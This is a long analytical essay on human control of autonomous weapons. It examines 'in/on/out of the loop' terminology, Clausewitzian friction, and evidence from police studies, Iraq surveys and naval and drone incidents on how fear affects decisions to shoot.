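# Human control of autonomous weapons and the role of fear, hesitation and friction in war

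## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "friction" mean?

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces already use such weapons in narrow roles, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells, and the prospect of wider use has led to a long dispute over how much of the decision to kill should stay with people. Soldiers in combat are often frightened and tired, and often wrong about what is in front of them. One claim in the dispute is that removing people from the decision would also remove their fear and confusion.

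This claim has two parts, one about fear and one about confusion, and a reader can accept one without the other. Salinas (2024), a US Army officer who led soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq, accepts the part about fear in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?* He expects machines to be invulnerable to the fear, fatigue, stress and hesitation that have always spoiled battle plans. He does not welcome this, because he thinks people may come to miss the restraint that those weaknesses put on killing. The part about confusion comes from a different group, optimists who expect networked sensors and artificial intelligence to show commanders nearly everything on the battlefield. Hughes (2020), an Air Force pilot with 1,100 combat hours, rejects their forecast in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*. He expects the same technology to make war more confusing for the people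 in it.

Phrases such as "taking the human out of the loop" tend to mix three separate questions: whether the decider is human, whether the decider is afraid and whether the situation is unclear. The loop terms describe only the human's role. The older word "friction" covers both fear and unclear situations.

### Where the loop comes from

Control engineers use "loop" for a repeating cycle of measurement and correction. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. A person is in the loop when the cycle cannot continue without them. A pilot who reads the instruments and moves the stick is in the loop. If the pilot hands over to the autopilot, the aircraft corrects its own course while the pilot supervises and can switch the autopilot off.

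Soldiers also have a second loop in mind, the OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). Orienting means fitting what one has just seen to what one already knows and expects. Boyd argued that the side that completes the cycle faster gains a growing advantage, because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already passed. The idea is still common. Timothy Grayson's chapter "Breaking the OODA Loop", in Wright's *Human Machine War*, treats faster decisions as a decisive advantage. People who think this way will tend to see a pause before firing as a disadvantage.

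Discussions of weapons combine the two loops. A weapon's sensor, computer and gun form an engineer's loop, and the person, if there is one, usually enters at Boyd's third stage, "decide", after the machine has done the observing and much of the orienting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, quotes a US Air Force prediction that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions rather than making them.

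### Three positions and three categories

The United States classifies its weapons using different terms. The governing directive is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), first issued in 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the directive's categories to the loop terms as follows.

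| Position | What the person does | Category in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves the target or the attack before the weapon attacks | Semi-autonomous: intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected |
| Human on the loop | Watches a weapon that selects and attacks by itself, and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous: operators can intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable damage occurs |
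| Human out of the loop | Can do nothing in time to affect the attack | Autonomous: once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator |

The pairing is usable but inexact, partly because the directive's categories overlap. Its definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, so a gun with a person on the loop counts as autonomous in American usage. The directive has no separate name for autonomous weapons that nobody can stop.

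Homing missiles are harder to classify. Some lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on and searches the space in front of it, which engineers call its acquisition basket. By then the crew may have no way to call the missile back. The directive still classes such a missile as semi-autonomous, though nobody appears to be in the loop, provided that the crew follows procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the basket when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends on a choice somebody made before launch and on a good chance that the situation will not have changed since. If another vessel drifts into the basket, the missile may home on it and would still count as semi-autonomous.

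The classification therefore depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive, an operator can select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, but not a type of target. A missile sent against four particular tanks on a road is semi-autonomous. The same missile, with no change to its hardware, is an autonomous weapon if it is programmed to look for any tank of that model in the next valley.

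"In the loop" also does not guarantee that a person acts at the last moment. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets, prioritize the chosen ones and determine when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets it engages. The weapon may therefore fire minutes after the operator's decision.

Human Rights Watch uses "fully autonomous" both for weapons with nobody on the loop and for weapons whose supervisor has too little power to matter. Observers can disagree about how much power a supervisor has in practice, even when they are judging the same weapon. Operators can also switch some weapons from one level of human control to another. South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry robot that the country installed for testing along its border with the North in 2010, could not fire without a human command, but an engineering journal reported that it also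 had an automatic mode. "In the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are therefore best read as descriptions of how a weapon is used in a given engagement, rather than as labels for a model of weapon.

### Twenty seconds at a ship's gun

Suppose a ship's radar picks up an object heading straight for the ship, with 20 seconds to impact. The ship carries a gun like the Phalanx, which the US Navy first installed in 1980. It can search for, track and engage a target, then check whether the target has been destroyed, all without help. Suppose also that the radar and computer take five seconds to find the object and classify it as a threat, and that the gun must open fire with at least five seconds left, or it will probably be too late. That leaves ten seconds in between.

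With a human in the loop, the operator and any officer whose permission he needs have those ten seconds to decide. The operator can look at the display, ask whether a friendly helicopter is due back, and approve or decline. If he does nothing, the gun does not fire, so hesitation, meaning delay or refusal to use force by someone able to use it, requires no effort. His hesitation may sink the ship if the object is a missile, but it saves the helicopter's crew if the object is the helicopter.

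When the operator is on the loop, the default reverses, and the gun fires unless he stops it. How long he has depends on the pause the designers built in. He would again have ten seconds if the gun waited until the last useful moment, but almost no time if it fired as soon as the computer classified the object. Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes, put the time for overriding the Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar System, a land-based version of the Phalanx, at half a second. A veto after the first shot is worth even less, since the gun fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 50 to 75 a second. An operator on the loop who hesitates in effect lets the gun fire. To hold back force, he must act quickly and confidently, which is close to the opposite of hesitating in the ordinary sense.

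With the human out of the loop, nobody can hesitate during the 20 seconds, though people could hesitate earlier. The captain may have spent an hour wondering whether to put the gun in that mode in a busy strait, and the engineers may have argued for years over what should count as a threat. But they were deliberating about kinds of object in conditions they had to imagine, and none of them considers the particular object the gun fires at.

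Real weapons are hard to place even in this simple scheme. *Losing Humanity* cites a US Army publication in which a human operator certifies the target of the land-based system, which would put him in the loop. Singer describes the operator of the same system as having little more than a veto, which would put him on the loop. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, sends its operator a recommendation and waits for the command to fire. He is in the loop by any definition, but he must answer almost instantly for the interception to work. How much an operator can do may depend as much on how long he has to decide as on whether he is described as in or on the loop. It also depends on how many other things he has to watch. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) asked whether one operator in charge of a dozen such weapons would still be exercising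 an appropriate level of judgement. In the ship example, twelve simultaneous alarms would leave the operator less than one second for each, instead of ten seconds for one.

### An objection to the vocabulary

Some people who work on military AI would drop the loop terms. One complaint from a writer in the magazine Providence, who has sat on many panels with Pentagon officials, is that speakers rarely say which loop they mean. His example is the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot identifies an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, finds the aircraft with its own radar and works out how to intercept it. The pilot is out of the loop if it covers only the interception, but in the loop if it covers the whole attack, beginning with his judgement. *Principles into Practice* makes the same point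 about narrow and broad loops and adds other positions, including "beside" the loop for joint work by person and machine and "after" it for later review.

His other, more fundamental complaint is that describing a person as in, on or out of a machine's control loop means starting with the machine's task and then finding a place for the person. He argues that if war is a human activity, we should first decide what the human has to do and then ask where a machine could help.

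The terms appear to mislead even careful readers. Human Rights Watch read the 2012 directive as recognising a basic requirement for a human in the loop for the use of lethal force, though the same review described how senior officials could waive the restrictions. Hughes wrote in 2020 that Pentagon policy mandated a human in the loop for offensive lethal decisions. According to the writer in Providence, that has never been the policy. The only such commitment he finds in the department's strategy and policy is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and it covers nuclear weapons. The 2023 directive supports his reading. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which, as the Congressional Research Service explains, does not require manual control of the weapon.

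The loop terms are still useful, however. The Congressional Research Service points out that the directive's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the weapon is. If "the loop" always refers to selecting and engaging targets, the terms can likewise show whether a person must act before the weapon uses force against a particular target. The AMRAAM pilot is then in the loop because he chose the aircraft, however well the missile steers itself. This seems to answer the complaint about ambiguity. The complaint about priorities is still good advice for designers, but it is no reason to stop asking who has to act.

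The terms do not describe the quality of human control. A person may have to approve each shot and still have no real choice. Hughes warns that under attack by swarms or very fast missiles, approval may become a foregone conclusion. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe a slower process, in which software that began as an analytic tool comes to direct more of the work and the decision loop loses its integrity. Such concerns underlie the demand for "meaningful human control", which requires that a person understand a weapon's attacks and be able to foresee and stop them. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, urges the Department of Defense to adopt this standard.

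### Friction

The term "friction" comes from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who writes in *On War* that it is the only idea that broadly captures the difference between real war and war on paper. He compares it to a journey. A traveller expects to cover the last two stages of the day's road before night, which is easy with fresh horses on a good highway. But he finds no horses at the station, or bad ones, then meets hills, poor roads and darkness, and is glad to arrive at all. Each obstacle is ordinary, but in war such obstacles pile up everywhere at once, and even a well-drilled army consists of individuals, any one of whom can cause a delay.

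Clausewitz uses "friction" in a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense is this accumulation of small hindrances. The broad sense, which he calls "general friction" at the end of Book I, also includes danger, bodily exertion and information. The broad sense is the one that matters for the argument about machines.

Clausewitz starts with danger, which he conveys by describing a newcomer walking towards a battle. The noise grows, shot begins to strike the ground nearby, someone the newcomer knows falls, and "even the bravest is at least to some degree confused". Pity at the sight of the wounded adds to the strain. Clausewitz says that reason does not work in these conditions as it does in a study. Habit dulls the effect within about half an hour, but an ordinary person never fully regains their calm. Fear, the decider's response to danger to himself or his comrades, is therefore part of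 friction from the start.

Exertion also affects judgement. Clausewitz observes that people who have just come through a failed operation are subdued and despondent about it, and he takes this as a measure of fatigue's effect on opinion.

Unreliable information would trouble even an officer who was rested and safe. Clausewitz writes that many of the reports that arrive in war are contradictory, more are false, and most are doubtful. An officer is lucky if his reports conflict, because he will then check them. He is worse off if false reports keep confirming one another until he acts on them.

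Chance also causes friction, even when nobody is frightened or foolish. Clausewitz's example is the weather. Fog hides the enemy, prevents a battery from firing at the right moment and keeps a report from reaching the general. Rain makes a three-hour march take eight hours.

Salinas expects autonomous weapons to lack fear, fatigue, stress and hesitation. These weaknesses correspond to danger and exertion on this list, but not to bad information or chance. He writes that battle plans fail for many reasons but that it comes down to people being "imperfect vessels of plans". Human imperfection does not explain Clausewitz's examples of fog and rain. A weapon without fear would remove one part of friction and leave the others, and even a tireless weapon, as Salinas acknowledges, needs fuel and wears out.

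Two points still support the claim. First, the part of friction that would be removed is large, since Clausewitz thought danger and exertion might be the greatest causes of friction. Second, one part of friction can worsen another. Clausewitz wrote that timidity acts as "a multiplier of lies and untruths", since frightened people readily believe bad news and exaggerate it when they pass it on. Less fear should therefore mean somewhat fewer false reports, though it would not prevent those that begin with a faulty sensor or an enemy's trick. Whether better machines could also reduce those is disputed.

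The example of the ship's gun shows that the three matters are separate. If the operator moves to a control room on shore, with the same display and the same authority to approve or refuse, the object no longer threatens him, though he may still fear for his comrades on board. A human still makes the decision, and the mark on his screen is just as hard to tell from a returning helicopter. If software replaces him, nobody at the controls can be afraid, but the software still has to classify the same radar return.

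## What do fear and hesitation do to a person deciding whether to shoot?

Frightened people sometimes shoot someone who is no threat, and sometimes fail to shoot someone who is about to kill them. People who want to take fear out of killing decisions usually worry about shots fired too soon, while those who value fear as a restraint count on it to prevent some shots. The evidence is uneven, and much of what people cite as evidence about fear is about anger or expectation.

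Psychologists describe such decisions in terms of sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a legitimate target from anyone else, and threshold, which is how much evidence of a threat the person demands before firing. A checkpoint guard who fires at every car that fails to slow down has a low threshold. He will stop more bombers than a guard who waits to see a weapon, but he will also kill more innocent drivers. Only better sensitivity, for example from a clearer view of the car, reduces both mistakes at once. If fear makes people shoot badly, it matters whether it makes them worse at telling who is dangerous or makes them demand less evidence before firing.

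### Police officers facing a cannon

Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot*, tested how fear affects the decision to shoot in 36 experienced police officers. According to *The Anxiety Bias*, an online summary of the experiment, each officer stood five metres from a life-size screen, holding a pistol that fired blanks and marked its aim with a laser. Suspects appeared suddenly from behind objects. Some drew a gun and fired, and the officer was supposed to shoot them. Others showed empty hands and surrendered. Each officer faced 48 suspects with a pellet cannon switched off and 48 with it switched on. When it was on, it shot 15-millimetre plastic pellets at the officer's legs as armed suspects fired. The pellets hit each officer five to seven times, and heart rates and reported anxiety rose.

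The officers shot about 12 per cent of the surrendering suspects with the cannon off and about 18 per cent with it on. With the cannon on, they also shot less accurately and responded faster to armed suspects, in 467 milliseconds on average instead of 493. Twenty of the officers wore eye trackers, which showed almost no difference in where they looked or for how long. The researchers concluded that anxious officers saw much the same scene but acted more on their expectation of a threat and less on what the suspect was holding.

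Fear seems to have lowered the officers' threshold for shooting. If the evidence of threat varies among surrendering suspects along a bell curve, the rise from 12 to 18 per cent in the share shot means that the threshold fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small shift with a noticeable effect. The result does not quite prove that officers remained equally able to tell armed suspects from surrendering ones. A lower threshold should also make them shoot more of the armed suspects, but that increase would be hard to see if they already shot nearly all of them. Still, their quicker responses are what one would expect if they demanded less evidence. In another of the group's experiments, officers fired earlier when the approaching suspect held an electrical knife rather than a plastic one, although their estimates of the distance did not change.

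Officers who knew that nothing would hit them still shot 12 per cent of surrendering suspects, so about two-thirds of the wrongful shots under threat would probably have happened without the cannon. In both conditions, wrongful shots came about 100 milliseconds sooner than correct shots at armed suspects, which suggests that the officers fired before they could make out what the suspect was holding. Fear increased the errors, but haste and expectation caused most of them.

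A low threshold for shooting can be partly rational for someone in danger. *Shoot or Don’t Shoot*, a similarly titled study of police cadets, describes an experiment in which suspects with a gun pointed at the ground needed 360 milliseconds on average to raise it, aim and fire. Officers who already had their guns trained on the suspect needed 380 milliseconds from his first movement to shoot back. An officer who waits to see the gun come up therefore fires 20 milliseconds after the suspect, on average. The anxious officers facing the cannon fired 26 milliseconds faster, but they also shot more surrendering suspects. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gain in speed is about the size of the gap.

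A simulator study of 36 officers is limited evidence about war. Pellets frighten people less than bullets do, and the participants were less anxious by temperament than the general population, so real fear might have a larger effect. It might also have a different effect, because the test gave participants little reason to freeze or take cover. *A Reasonable Officer*, which used a more realistic police exercise, suggests that such errors are not limited to on-screen tests. In that exercise, 27.9 per cent of participants made at least one lethal-force error. Most of the officers who erred shot a bystander who had quickly pulled out a phone and pointed it at them while saying that he was filming.

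Training is not a simple fix for this. In *Training with anxiety* (Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, 2011), one group of officers practised against an opponent who shot back with soap cartridges, and afterwards anxiety no longer spoiled their aim. But aiming is a different skill from choosing whom to shoot. In *A Reasonable Officer*, the odds that an officer would shoot a person who was holding a knife and threatening only to harm himself rose by 37 per cent with each additional level of training. Perhaps training had taught the officers to treat any knife as a lethal threat, which would have lowered their threshold for shooting even without fear.

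### Anger in Iraq

The best-known figures on emotion and misconduct among soldiers at war come from *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), which reports a survey for the US Army Surgeon General. The army's fourth such team questioned 1,320 soldiers and a smaller number of Marines in Iraq in 2006, and was the first to ask about battlefield ethics.

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, uses a survey of troops in Iraq to argue that robots could behave better than soldiers. About 10 per cent of the troops admitted to mistreating noncombatants, which the survey defined as unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone, or unnecessarily damaging or destroying Iraqi property. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment as those with low levels. The increase was nearly as large among troops who had experienced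 heavy combat and those who showed signs of a mental health problem. Troops who had lost a member of their team also reported more ethical violations.

Harsh attitudes were much more common than harsh acts. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. The Sun Journal reported that about a third said they had insulted or cursed at civilians. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official who credited leadership and training with keeping angry troops from acting on their thoughts. That gives them too much credit, since one in ten admitted to acting on such thoughts and anger doubled the likelihood of doing so. But the gap between attitudes and acts suggests that something was holding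 many angry people back.

The survey is weaker evidence about fear than its frequent citation suggests. It measured anger directly, but not fear. Combat exposure is a poor substitute, because a soldier who sees more combat meets more danger, loses more friends and also has more opportunities to mistreat someone. Danger alone cannot explain the mistreatment, because more than three-quarters of the troops said they had been at risk of serious injury or death, and most of them reported no mistreatment. The reported acts were also kicks and broken property, usually against people already within the soldier's power, rather than split-second decisions to fire.

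The link with anger seems fairly solid. *Army Announces Fifth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) Assessment* (Boyce, 2008) reports that the army's next survey, in autumn 2007, found the link again and little change in unethical behaviour. Both surveys relied on what troops chose to admit, so the true rates may well be higher. Fear may contribute by feeding the anger, but these data cannot separate the two.

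### Riflemen who did not fire

The most famous evidence that soldiers hold back comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a journalist who became a US Army combat historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he claimed that in an average infantry company only about 15 per cent of the men fired at the enemy during an engagement, although some 80 per cent had the opportunity. He wrote that the figure rarely rose above 25 per cent even in the most aggressive companies, and that it hardly varied with experience, terrain or the kind of enemy. Arkin says the claim was based on interviews with 400 men, but Marshall himself wrote of about 400 infantry companies, which would be a far larger sample.

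S.L.A. Marshall probably never made a systematic count of which soldiers fired. The historian Roger Spiller, in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988), searched Marshall's surviving notebooks and found no sign of one. Marshall's wartime assistant, who sat in on many of the interviews, could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Spiller also calculated that, at the pace Marshall described, interviewing 400 companies would have taken him until well after the war ended. He concluded that Marshall most likely invented the systematic data behind the ratio.

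Spiller's case shows that Marshall had no good grounds for his number, but the number could still have been roughly right by luck. The Canadian historian Robert Engen, in *Canadians Under Fire* (2009), found evidence against the number itself. He used wartime questionnaires completed by Canadian infantry officers with recent battle experience. The officers did not describe a widespread failure to fire, and some complained that their men fired too much. They commanded Canadians rather than Americans, and they may have missed what individual riflemen were doing or preferred not to report it, but their answers were written down at the time.

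Without a trustworthy percentage, we can plausibly claim only that some soldiers who could fire do not, in some engagements. Arkin cites a study in which half of the pilots who flew F-86 jets in the Korean War never fired their guns, but this doesn't show that they hesitated, because a pilot may never get behind an enemy aircraft. Police research offers a better parallel. *Shoot or Don't Shoot* reports that Norwegian officers in real confrontations tended to hold their fire until a threat had turned into an actual attack, even though they had guns and legal authority to shoot, and waiting put them at some risk.

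The fact that a soldier did not fire does not show why. He may have been too frightened to raise his head, seen nobody to shoot at, or been unwilling to kill. Yet people have drawn firm but opposing conclusions from Marshall's ratio. Many in the army treated it as a training failure, to be corrected with more realistic practice and closer leadership. Arkin lists it among the shortcomings of human soldiers, who were "not cowardly" but lacked an "offensive spirit". Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, read it in *On Killing* (1995) as evidence of a deep human aversion to killing other people. Marshall's own views gave support to both sides, since he wanted more men to fire but also thought that the ordinary healthy person has an inner resistance to taking life.

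If Grossman is right, the reluctance to kill is morally attractive but indiscriminate. Marshall's riflemen who did not fire mostly spared enemy soldiers, whom the law of war allowed them to shoot, and their own comrades suffered some of the consequences. Because the reluctance applies to everyone, it will save some civilians, but it won't make the soldier any better at recognising them.

### Two ships in the Persian Gulf

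Two US Navy disasters in the same waters, less than fourteen months apart, show both kinds of error. On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling international waters. Thirty-seven of the crew died, and the ship never fired a weapon.

Nobody on board seems to have got as far as hesitating over whether to shoot. The navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the crew had tracked the aircraft continuously after picking it up on radar (Department of the Navy, 2018). When it was 30 miles away it turned towards the ship, and less than five minutes later the first missile hit. The officer directing the ship's defence knew that such a fighter could carry Exocets with a range of about 38 nautical miles. He assumed that it would fly past at a distance of 11 or more,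 and he and his team prepared to collect data for the report they would have to file afterwards.

The rest of the ship was just as relaxed. The weapons control officer's post was vacant, and a fire control technician had left the room on personal business. The ship's second-in-command came in on routine matters about five minutes before the attack, stayed, and noticed nothing wrong. The captain had asked earlier why another ship was reporting the fighter when his own had not detected it. Nobody told him once the radar had found it, and he went to his cabin. The close-in gun, a Phalanx, remained on stand-by. The pilot had already fired when the watch tried to get ready.

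Captain Glenn Brindel disputed Sharp's account. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, he admits deficiencies in the watch but blames radars and electronics that "did not function as advertised". The automatic tracker for the air-search radar was indeed out of order, but the crew had a track and did not act on it, and faulty electronics do not explain the empty posts. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports Sharp's conclusion that the ship's systems, properly used, could have defended it without waiting for a first hit. A little more fear would have given someone a reason to call the captain, and might have saved the ship.

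Rules of engagement can lower the threshold for shooting even when nobody is afraid. In the endorsement that opens the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalls that commanders in the Gulf received revised rules after the attack on the USS Stark. These rules stressed that commanders did not have to wait until somebody shot at them, and that they had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships and crews.

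On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had made the ship heel sharply. At that moment Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by airliners and Iranian warplanes. The flight was 27 minutes late, was heading towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings. Intelligence had predicted an unusual attack around the 4th of July weekend, and Iranian F-14 fighters had recently moved to the same airfield.

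An operator on Vincennes picked up an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was not sending it. The signal may have come from another aircraft near the Bandar Abbas airfield, because the operator had pointed his equipment there and had to move it by hand to follow the contact. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the room disputed the label. The altitude reports that reached Captain Will Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, when the officer passing on tactical information began reporting that it was descending. Three others agreed, though the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently.

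Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. He had less than five minutes between learning of the contact and deciding. The airliner was climbing, at more than 13,000 feet and about nine miles away. The missiles killed all 290 people on board. Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system, had recorded accurate data.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that stress had played a part and that crew members might unconsciously have distorted the data. This is called scenario fulfilment, which means fitting new information to the event one expects and discounting what contradicts it. On this account, once the crew expected an attacking F-14, they read the rising altitude on the screen as a dive. This explanation is persuasive, but *The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines another possibility,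 that the crew mixed up the computer-assigned track numbers of Flight 655 and another aircraft in the area. In that case someone may have read out the true altitude of the wrong aircraft, a mistake that a calm officer could also make.

Crowe instead argued that none of these errors had mattered much. He reasoned that an attacker could fly inside a civilian air corridor, send no military signal, and strike from 13,000 feet. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have stayed on the screen as "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe was hardly a neutral judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists his first public statements, including that the plane was diving and outside its usual corridor. But if his argument is right, it is more troubling than the charge of panic. Crowe wrote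 that Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise", and an airliner could do almost nothing in those few minutes to prove it was not a threat, apart from answering the radio or turning away.

The two crews did not have equal reason to be afraid, but they made a similar mistake. The watch on Stark expected a jet to fly past and discounted its turn towards the ship, while the crew of Vincennes expected an attack and discounted the aircraft's climb. On this reading, scenario fulfilment requires an expectation but not fear, although fear probably makes some expectations harder to give up. Between the two disasters, the navy had made its commanders readier to fire without making them correspondingly better at telling an airliner from a fighter. This reduced the risk of another ship being hit as Stark was, but increased the risk of shooting down an airliner like Flight 655.

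The rules left room for differences in temperament. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that in an earlier encounter between Vincennes and an Iranian frigate, Captain Robert Hattan of USS Sides thought Vincennes was too close and wanted to calm things down. Some proposed remedies addressed more than the crew's nerves. The Pentagon planned psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, but Crowe also wanted the navy to look into showing on the main display whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". That would improve sensitivity for frightened and calm operators alike.

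### When every report agrees

Even a clear display helps only if its information is correct. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake he made as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. His platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

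Fear and fatigue may have played a part in Ramos's decision. He remembers unease in his squad leaders' voices, and everyone must have been exhausted after 20 hours. But he does not say that he panicked, and he describes a decision that looked well supported. It is a modern case of Clausewitz's false reports that confirm one another. Three sources agreed, but perhaps not independently. If the snipers and machine gunners knew from the intercepts that the enemy was close, they would have been ready to take any movement on the ridge for the enemy, and each new report would have added less evidence than it seemed to.

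A more hesitant officer might have asked where each of his own men was. But he would still have believed that the enemy was about to attack, and if he had been right, the delay could also have led to deaths. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he wants a person to make the decision. By his own account, however, every input he had pointed the same way. To find a contradiction, the software would have needed data he lacked, such as a reliable position for each Ranger on the ridge.

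## Do the mistakes stop when the person decides from a safe distance?

Ramos and the crew of Vincennes were in danger when they made their mistakes, so fear is a possible explanation. A drone crew in Nevada is in no danger from the people it watches on a road in Afghanistan. If that crew mistakes a family for a group of fighters, fear for their own lives can't be the reason. Remote warfare is therefore close to an experiment that removes the danger while still leaving the decision to a human.

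The experiment is imperfect because drone crews can still fear for comrades. They often work for troops on the ground whose voices they hear over the radio, and who may also give the order to fire. The best-documented strikes are also the ones that went wrong, because generals investigate those. These cases can show that people in safety still make terrible mistakes, but not how often, or whether frightened people would have made more.

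### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

At 2.45 on the morning of 21 February 2010, three Chinook helicopters took off from an outpost in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). US special forces and Afghan soldiers were soon tracking insurgents near the village of Khod. The three vehicles that caught the Americans' attention were on a main road about seven miles away, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. The vehicles carried some 30 civilians. A crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada followed them with a Predator drone.

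Analysts in Florida raised doubts hours before the strike, when they watched the same video as the drone's crew and reported at least one child. *Anatomy of an Afghan War Tragedy* (David Cloud, 2011) describes a transcript of the crew's conversations that the Los Angeles Times obtained. The drone's camera operator did not believe that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quick to call out children but not a rifle. The controller with the ground troops asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The crew answered that they looked more like adolescents or teenagers. Village elders later said that boys aged three and four were among the dead.

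The crew treated nearly everything else as confirmation. When the passengers got out and prayed, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. When the convoy turned away from the American troops, the crew thought it was still manoeuvring to attack them. The crew showed the same scenario fulfilment that the Vincennes investigation described, although nobody was attacking them.

There was some time pressure, though it had little to do with self-defence. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that at 5.31 the commander of an AC-130 gunship warned that he was at the limit of his fuel and could stay five more minutes at most unless he had something to shoot at. The ground commander let that deadline pass and ordered the strike only later that morning, when attack helicopters fired on the convoy. The Associated Press' *Drone crew from Creech Air Force Base blamed for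 Afghan civilian deaths* reports that 23 civilians were killed and 12 wounded.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the army's investigation, blamed the drone crew and two command posts. The crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was harmless, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), and the general commanding NATO forces punished six officers. The official summary, available from the US military's media service, DVIDS, also faults the command posts for not giving the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat.

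That summary credits the ground commander with "tactical patience" for letting the situation develop for several hours, even though he had enemies nearby. The crew in Nevada, who were in no danger, supplied much of the bad information. They may well have been afraid for him and his men, so the case doesn't rule out fear. But his patience could not help much while he lacked a clear understanding of who was in the vehicles and where they were going, and the reports he collected as he waited came from people who had already made up their minds.

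### Eight hours over Kabul

On 29 August 2021, the United States was two days from leaving Afghanistan. A bombing at Kabul airport three days earlier had killed at least 182 people, including 13 American troops, and intelligence warned of more attacks. A US strike cell, the team that directs drone attacks, followed a white Toyota Corolla through the city for eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family. Seven of the dead were children, the youngest aged two, according to a list published by CIVIC, which campaigns to protect civilians.

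Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people and found no violation of law. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports existing beliefs.

The computer bag is the clearest example. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said explained that the airport bomber had used such a bag, and that the analysts saw Ahmadi hand one over after stopping at a suspected Islamic State location. But many office workers carry computer bags. A behavior is evidence of a plot only to the extent that plotters do it more often than other people, and small overestimates of that difference compound quickly. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the driver is a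 bomber, and doubles them after each of six ordinary errands. He ends at 64 to 20, or better than three to one, although bombers are no more likely than other people to run those errands. In the same way, the strike cell may have grown more confident over eight hours of watching without gaining any real evidence.

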